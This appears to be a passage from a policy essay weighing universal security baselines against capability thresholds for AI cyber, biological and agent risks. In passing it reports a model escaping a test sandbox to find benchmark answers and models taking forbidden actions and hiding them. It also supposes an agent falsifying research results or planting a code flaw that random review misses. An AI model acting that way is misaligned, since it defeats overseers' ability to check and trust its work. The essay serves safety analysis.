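Someone who downloads Kimi and connects it to tools is a deployer, so a broad baseline would cover them on paper. This works well enough for the invoice firm, which has its own reason to use the controls because it doesn't want its agent to pay fraudsters. But a ransomware gang wants its agent to get into other people's computers. It will give the agent an open connection and stolen passwords, and it won't keep a log for an inspector. Hacking is already a crime, and people who risk prison for it will hardly worry about a fine for skipping an access review. Compliance in the harm formula is therefore close to zero for the people who cause this harm.

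Once a model's files have spread, a developer such as Moonshot has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than it would with a hosted model. The safeguards it ships may also do little. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive hacking in tests by the US and UK governments. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

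Requiring hosting companies to check who their customers are and cut off accounts used for attacks might catch some of these users. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many people would have to rent machines to run it. Criminals could still use smaller models, stolen servers or a host in a country with no such rule.

### Do thresholds do any better?

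Supporters of a baseline can fairly reply that thresholds fail here too. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting access to Mythos moot.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed models in hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If Epoch's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking ability that anyone could download could be expected by about November 2026.

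So the reply holds only once the weights are public. Before that, one identifiable company has the only copy, and a law could require tests, more filtering or a delay. The US would have trouble enforcing a threshold against Moonshot, but China has authority over the company. AsiaOne reports that in October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware. A threshold can also keep a closed model closed, which gives defenders roughly half a year of extra time. Whether that matters depends on how they use it. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

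A better argument for the baseline is that it can protect the victims of attacks. Installing software updates promptly, requiring a second login check and dividing networks make an attack harder, whoever is behind it and whichever model they downloaded. Unlike a capability threshold, these measures remain useful after a model's weights become public.

The rules may have to become stricter. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview could repeatedly write working exploits for flaws that the next version of the browser had already fixed. If attackers can do this within a day or so of a fix appearing, the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for critical updates is too long. The deadlines in a baseline therefore depend on what attackers' AI can do, even if the baseline applies to everyone regardless of the AI they use. Anthropic's framework calls for a legally binding pace of updates for critical infrastructure.

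Ordinary containment is still worthwhile for honest users of open models. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### A customer who wants a weapon

A paying customer with a valid login could ask a hosted model for help with a biological weapon without breaking any operational security rule. Only text would leave the network, and the customer is authorized to receive it. The log would record the conversation, and the police might read it afterwards, but logging would not stop the model from answering.

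The useful protections instead include training the model to refuse, running software that blocks dangerous answers as the model writes them, and checking who the customer is. Strong blocks also hinder legitimate biologists, so a developer needs to know whether its model is capable enough to justify the blocks.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon of either kind with catastrophic potential and use it. The higher one concerns novel weapons. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had passed the lower threshold, but thought the model might save even experts substantial time. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic planned to apply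 real-time blocking.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats Opus 5.5, a later model, as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The best experiment on beginners found that AI assistance had little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. The tasks represented the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

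Those percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people who already have laboratory training.

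Supporters of universal rules could apply them at the point where a person has to obtain materials. Anthropic's framework recommends that companies making synthetic DNA screen every order for known or predicted hazards and verify customers who ask for worrying sequences. This baseline applies to a different industry, and it works whether the customer got advice from Mythos, Kimi or a textbook. It would do less against someone who already has the materials or can order from a country without screening. Screening makes a failure of the model's safeguards less dangerous, but it isn't a reason to stop testing what models know.

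### How much protection do the weights need?

A government that couldn't get access to Mythos Preview might try to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security according to the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the operation |
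|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

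The right security level depends on what a thief could do with the model. Level 2 might be reasonable for a company that has trained a small translation model, since no government would spend $10 million to steal it. The same level would leave the weights of Mythos Preview almost unprotected against a foreign intelligence service. If the law set level 5 for everybody, the translation company would have to close. Under Anthropic's framework, security should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise".

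Grading a set of weights by consequence means finding out what the model can do, which requires the capability tests that a pure baseline was supposed to avoid. A supporter of the baseline might answer that the grid standards already grade systems by consequence without assessing how capable the computer is. They can do so because an engineer can calculate how much power a substation carries.

Ordinary controls still provide much of the protection at every level. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes. A thief could copy it in 50 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If a separate device limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, copying takes about 35 days, which gives the security team a month to notice. This basic egress control would hinder a state as well as an amateur. It wouldn't stop an employee from carrying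 out a disk, so the higher levels also need physical security and staff vetting.

Open weights reduce the value of such a theft, because a state willing to wait six months can probably download a model with similar hacking ability for free. But a six-month head start is valuable to an intelligence service, particularly while most of the newly discovered flaws are still unpatched.

### Harm within the permissions

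An agent can also do damage using only the access it is meant to have. In its risk analysis for Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that tampers with its own organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. The company rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It had also, in rare cases, seen its models take clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seem to hide them.

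A research agent needs permission to record test results, and least privilege grants it. If the agent records a false result, no data leaves the network, the log shows an authorized agent writing to the correct file, and the next access review will find the permission justified.

Secure operation nevertheless limits many kinds of damage regardless of the model's goals, as the clothing shop's daily cap does. Behaviour tests, by contrast, have to predict what a model will do, and Anthropic's tests had failed to predict Mythos 5's behaviour. The argument for secure operation is most convincing for payments, deletions and network connections, where a separate system can count the agent's actions and block the next request.

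The case for operational security rules is much less convincing when the harm is hidden in the agent's work. Suppose a coding agent submits 200 changes a week and plants a flaw in one of them. If engineers closely examine ten changes chosen at random, they have a 5% chance of looking at the bad one. Even then they may miss the flaw, as people missed the one in OpenBSD for 27 years. A more capable agent can presumably hide a flaw better, so a level of checking that is enough for one model may be too little for its successor.

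Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so before allowing widespread internal use, the company spent 24 hours examining the model's behaviour for assurance that it would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic had never done this before, and the model passed. The company later found oversights in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much.
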